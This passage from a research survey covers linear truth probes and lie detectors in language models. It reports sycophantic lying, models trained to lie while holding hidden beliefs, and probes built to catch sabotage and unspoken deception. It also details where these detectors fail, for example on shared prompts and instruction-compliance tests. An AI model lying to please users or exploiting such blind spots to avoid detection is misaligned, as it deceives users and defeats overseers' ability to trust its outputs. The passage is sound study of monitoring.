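The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 works like one entry in a memorized addition table. Lindsey and colleagues looked for other text that activates it and found passages with no plus sign and no request to add anything. One was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, at the point where the year should appear. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and to predict its last digit the model has to add a number ending in 9 to one ending in 6. Another passage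 was a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict an observation's end time from its start time and the usual length.

The feature could respond to the digits in these passages without affecting the model's prediction. To test this, the researchers suppressed it and activated the feature for two numbers ending in 9 instead. The last digits of the model's predictions changed accordingly. This is a stronger case of generalization than most of the shared heads and circuits, because the same feature has the same effect on the answer in a bare sum and in a citation.

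The computation around the addition feature differs between the two cases. The sum's prompt contains both numbers, while for the citation the model has to recall roughly when the journal began and work out that volumes correspond to years. Different features supply the numbers in each case, and the addition feature then processes them in the same way. A transfer test on the whole circuit for "36+59=" could therefore fail on the citation even though one of the circuit's central parts works the same way in both.

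Lindsey and colleagues started from passages in which the feature was active, so their examples show that the model can use it in other kinds of text, but not how often the model relies on it when ordinary text calls for addition. Measuring that would require collecting passages that involve adding a 6 and a 9, without first checking whether the feature is active, and counting how many predictions change when it is suppressed.

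## Truth directions trained on one set of statements

Researchers can use labeled examples to find a direction in a model's activity that tracks a chosen property, whereas the sparse autoencoders in earlier experiments find directions without anyone specifying what each should represent. Truth is a useful property to track because a direction that tracked it everywhere could reveal when a model states something false that it could have got right. Researchers usually find a truth direction using one kind of statement, so they have to test whether it also works on other kinds, on the model's own answers, and on lies.

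### What a linear probe measures

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation vector x by a weight and adds up the results:

score = θ · x + b = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + ... + b

If the score is positive, the probe classifies the statement as true. The weights θ define a direction. Moving x along it raises the score, while moving x at right angles to it leaves the score unchanged. Logistic regression chooses θ and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. A simpler method sets θ to the average vector for true statements minus the average vector for false ones.

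Real activation vectors contain thousands of numbers, but an invented example with two shows what can go wrong. In it, x₁ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, while x₂ is 1 if the statement mentions a city and its country and −1 if it mentions the wrong country. The last three columns give the scores of three probes, with b = 0.

| Statement | x₁ | x₂ | θ = (1, 0) | θ = (0, 1) | θ = (1, 1) |
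|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

All three probes classify the first two statements perfectly, but only (1, 0) tracks truth. From only those two statements, both training methods would produce (1, 1), which is useless on the negated ones. From all four, they would produce a direction along x₁ alone. So a probe can seem to track truth because its dataset is narrow, much as the BERT neurons seemed to have a clear theme within one dataset.

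Researchers often evaluate probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe scores every false statement higher than every true one.

### Simple statements and their negations

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested transfer between sets of simple statements in three Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The sets covered topics such as the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and comparisons of numbers. In the two larger models, probes trained only on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", correctly classified over 95% of the statements about Spanish words, even though the two sets share almost no vocabulary or subject matter.

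They also checked whether the probes might only be detecting probable text. Truth correlated with the 70-billion-parameter model's log probability at 0.85 for statements about cities, but at −0.63 for the negated versions, because "France" is a likely word after "The city of Paris is not in" even though it makes the statement false. Probes trained to recognize likely text did worse than chance on some of the sets where probability and truth conflicted.

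In at least some layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was roughly at right angles to the one for their negations. Training on both the statements and their negations improved transfer, but it was unclear whether the model had one truth direction or several.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found that two directions explained most of the pattern. They approximated the activation for a statement as

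x ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction t_G points from false to true in both cases. The direction t_P does so for affirmative statements but reverses for negated ones, like x₂ in the invented example. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a mixture of the two.

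Bürger and colleagues tested this in Llama 3 8B by training on five topics and testing on a sixth. The general direction, t_G, worked on both affirmative and negated statements, while t_P misclassified nearly all the negated ones. They then built a classifier around t_G and compared it with logistic regression trained on the same data. The two were about equally accurate on new topics (93.9% and 94.5%), so including negated statements in the training data was probably enough to solve the problem with negation. The t_G classifier did better on statements joined by "and" or "or" (75.1% against 70.2%) and on 104 of the model's own replies in role-play scenarios, some of which gave it a reason to lie (95% against 79%).

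### Errors in a model's own answers

Results were much less encouraging when researchers used probes to predict whether a model had answered a question correctly. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) tested this on ten datasets with four models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The researchers read the activations at the tokens of the answer, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about Connecticut.

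The probes worked well when tested on the dataset they were trained on. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, their AUROC was 0.85 on trivia and 0.92 on mathematics, compared with 0.75 and 0.71 for a baseline that used the lowest logit among the answer's tokens. When Orgad and colleagues tested the probes on other datasets, most still scored above 0.5, but they rarely beat the baseline. The scoring was also generous. A probe that ranked answers backward got as much credit as one that ranked them correctly, so no probe could score below 0.5. Transfer worked best between tasks that needed similar skills, such as recalling facts.

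Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Their seven datasets covered general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology, arithmetic and harder word problems. They compared probes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Qwen, most pairs of probes scored below 0.5. The exception was the pair trained on two sets of general-knowledge questions, which scored above 0.7 and transferred well.

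They also trained probes on six datasets and tested them on the seventh. On average, the probes accepted 52% of the correct answers and 34% of the wrong ones, which is about 59% accuracy if correct and wrong answers are equally common. With a stricter threshold, the probes accepted only 9% of the wrong answers, but also only 24% of the correct ones.

These findings don't directly contradict those of Marks and Tegmark, who excluded question answering from their definition of truth. A model can process "The city of Paris is in Japan" and represent it as false. When the model itself gives a wrong answer, it may have no better information. A probe can then detect only signs of uncertainty, which may well differ between arithmetic and biology. The failures are therefore stronger evidence against a general error detector than against a general direction for the truth of statements.

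### Whether failed transfer means separate directions

Low cosine similarity is also weaker evidence for separate directions than it seems. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used 50 school science questions to find a direction in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, then used it to choose answers to biology questions. This was 20.4 percentage points more accurate than choosing the most probable answer, even though the direction had a cosine similarity below 0.16 with one found on biology questions. The biology direction itself brought no improvement and came from at most 30 examples, so it may have been a poor estimate. However, the science direction lowered accuracy by 11.0 points on a sentence-completion task, and in a separate test it did not help choose among free-form answers to trivia questions.

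Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that a model can have general and specific truth directions at once, and that training on one dataset may recover a mixture of them. They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B and wrote statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fiction, and ethical judgments. Probes trained on any one type transferred well to the others. They mostly failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on two kinds of lying:

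- **Sycophantic lying:** The model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert.
- **Expectation-inverted lying:** The prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement counts as the lie.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one, so some direction works for all of them, even though probes trained on single datasets didn't find it. When Ying and colleagues removed the general directions from the activations, they could still train probes that worked on one dataset and were near chance on the rest, so the model also has directions specific to single datasets.

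To predict which probes would transfer, they adjusted cosine similarity to ignore directions in which the activations hardly vary:

adjusted similarity = θ_AᵀΣθ_B / √(θ_AᵀΣθ_A · θ_BᵀΣθ_B)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. The adjusted measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The 98% figure is less surprising given that the formula calculates the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe works there and the other gives similar scores, the other must work too. Still, the comparison shows that two probes can have low ordinary cosine similarity even when they classify the same statements in much the same way.

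Transfer also depends on the model's training. Probes trained on four of the truth types had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.62 in the version tuned for chat.

### Probes for lies

Developers would most like to use these probes to detect lies. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested several published probes under role-play. They asked three models factual questions, with the model acting sometimes as an ordinary assistant and sometimes as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant.

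The probes differed mainly in their training data. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained one in 2025 on factual statements that followed an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and another on role-play scenarios with a reason to lie. A probe from Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?*, reads the model's answer to that follow-up question. Cundy and Gleave had used 129,776 truthful and dishonest replies. Von Klinski and colleagues compared these with a probe of their own in three tests:

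- **Separate prompts:** The true answers follow the assistant prompt and the false ones follow the character prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt.
- **Shared prompt:** Both answers follow the character prompt.
- **Compliance:** The correct answer breaks a formatting instruction, and the wrong answer follows it.

The table gives AUROC in Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training data | Separate prompts | Shared prompt | Compliance |
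|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts in a chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Honest or dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play scenarios (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" (Cooney) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| 129,776 replies (Cundy and Gleave) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts plus forced wrong answers (von Klinski) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

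All six probes look useful with separate prompts, but two of them fall below chance with a shared prompt. On the compliance test, the five earlier probes in the table usually gave the wrong answer the higher truth score, which suggests that they partly detect whether the model was following instructions. A probe that fails this test clearly measures something other than truth alone, but the test is artificial, and the probe might still detect many ordinary lies.

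The format of the training data mattered too. A probe trained on the same simple facts outside the chat format scored 0.628 with separate prompts, while the probe in the table scored 0.899.

Studies disagree about which probes generalize partly because they define lies differently. When a model plays a character who says false things, von Klinski and colleagues count the false statements as lies, whereas Ying and colleagues count the true ones as lies in their expectation-inverted test. If the two kinds of prompt affect a model in similar ways, a probe that does well on one test should do badly on the other.

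It is also hard to establish that a model believes the opposite of what it states. Cooney and colleagues found that many models trained to lie don't clearly meet this condition, so earlier successes and failures at detecting their lies are hard to interpret. They built 13 models with verified hidden beliefs. Detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these than on models only prompted to lie.

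Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, used a more powerful method than a linear probe. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to judge whether a reply was a lie, training on half of their lie types and testing on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training but reached only 0.70–0.75 on the others, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Transfer depended on superficial similarity between lie types. A detector trained on cases where a model denied being able to draw with text characters also worked on deliberately poor chess moves, but detectors trained on factual lies didn't work on role-play. Uncertain labels may account for part of the gap, since a check by a stronger model changed about a quarter of them. The paper also cites a similar failure across lie types on Liars' Bench, an earlier set of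 tests.

### Training on more varied data

All these failures may have occurred because the training data was too narrow. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, by Liu, Chen and colleagues, supports this explanation. According to Ying and colleagues, the paper's probes lost about 25% in accuracy on new data when trained on one dataset, but transferred well when trained on more than 40.

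Other results show that variety alone isn't enough. Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six quite different tasks, but it still failed on the seventh, and a more complex classifier did no better. Hopkins and colleagues saw no improvement on new lie types when they combined more datasets. The joint probe of Ying and colleagues succeeded, but its training data included examples from every dataset on which they tested it. When Azizian and colleagues trained on all seven tasks, they also came close to the accuracy of task-specific probes. Both studies show that one probe can work on several tasks it was trained on, which is easier than working on a new one.

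Adding the right contrast to the training data seems to matter more than adding more data. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a probe on only three topics, but a third of its examples included an instruction to give the wrong answer. In those examples, the true answer was improbable and violated the instruction, so the probe couldn't succeed by tracking probability or compliance. Its perfect score on the compliance test is unsurprising because the training data was designed to separate truth from compliance. Its score of 0.976 on the role-play test is more informative because no role-play appeared in training. The probe trained on 129,776 replies scored 0.901 on the same test.

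*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) also points out that a probe can't learn to distinguish the true answer from the answer the instructions call for if the two always coincide in its training data, however much data there is. When contexts where they differed were added, a probe recovered the truth with an AUROC of 1.000, though this was on a single task and the training set was also larger.

Researchers can only add contrasts they have thought of, and they have missed some. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for known confusions, including compliance, but scored 0.171 on the shared-prompt test. A broad dataset might include contrasts nobody planned. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses such a dataset, with 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and reports that probes trained on it detect sabotage and unspoken deception. About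 three-quarters of the transcripts are existing examples with follow-up questions added, so the dataset may be less varied than its size suggests.

Another option is to restrict what a probe can read. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports better transfer from probes that use only the main directions in which a model's activations differ between personas. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, recommend giving up on a universal detector. A single probe improved AUROC by 0.032 over their baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The second figure is an upper limit because they chose the probes after seeing the results. A developer would also need to know which type of deception to expect.

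### Reading truth and using it

A probe can detect a property that the model never uses. Testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention, as ablating a component does. Marks and Tegmark gave Llama 2 a few Spanish translations labeled "TRUE" or "FALSE", followed by an unlabeled false one. They added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of that statement. An effect of 0 means the model's answer didn't change, and 1 means it called the false statement true as confidently as it would a true one.

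| Training data | Method | Effect in 13B model | Effect in 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Cities | Difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The two methods classified the translations about equally accurately, but in the 13-billion-parameter model their directions had very different effects. High accuracy on new statements therefore doesn't show that the model uses the direction. An effect on the model's answers doesn't show that a direction represents truth either, because the direction for likely text (last row) changed the answers almost as much as the truth directions did. Probability and truth had a correlation of 0.95 for the Spanish translations,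 so this test couldn't separate them well. Repeating it on negated statements, where the two conflict, would be more informative.

Ying and colleagues tested general and specific directions in Llama 3.1 8B. They shifted the model's activations along each direction and measured the change in the log probability of the right answer to a factual question relative to a wrong one. Most of the specific directions increased it, with an average gain of 0.05, while the general one reduced it by 0.07. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a combination that a probe can read but the model doesn't use. But the effects are small, and the test favored directions found on factual data because all the questions were factual. Running it on sycophantic answers as well would show whether the general direction has no role or only does little for factual recall.
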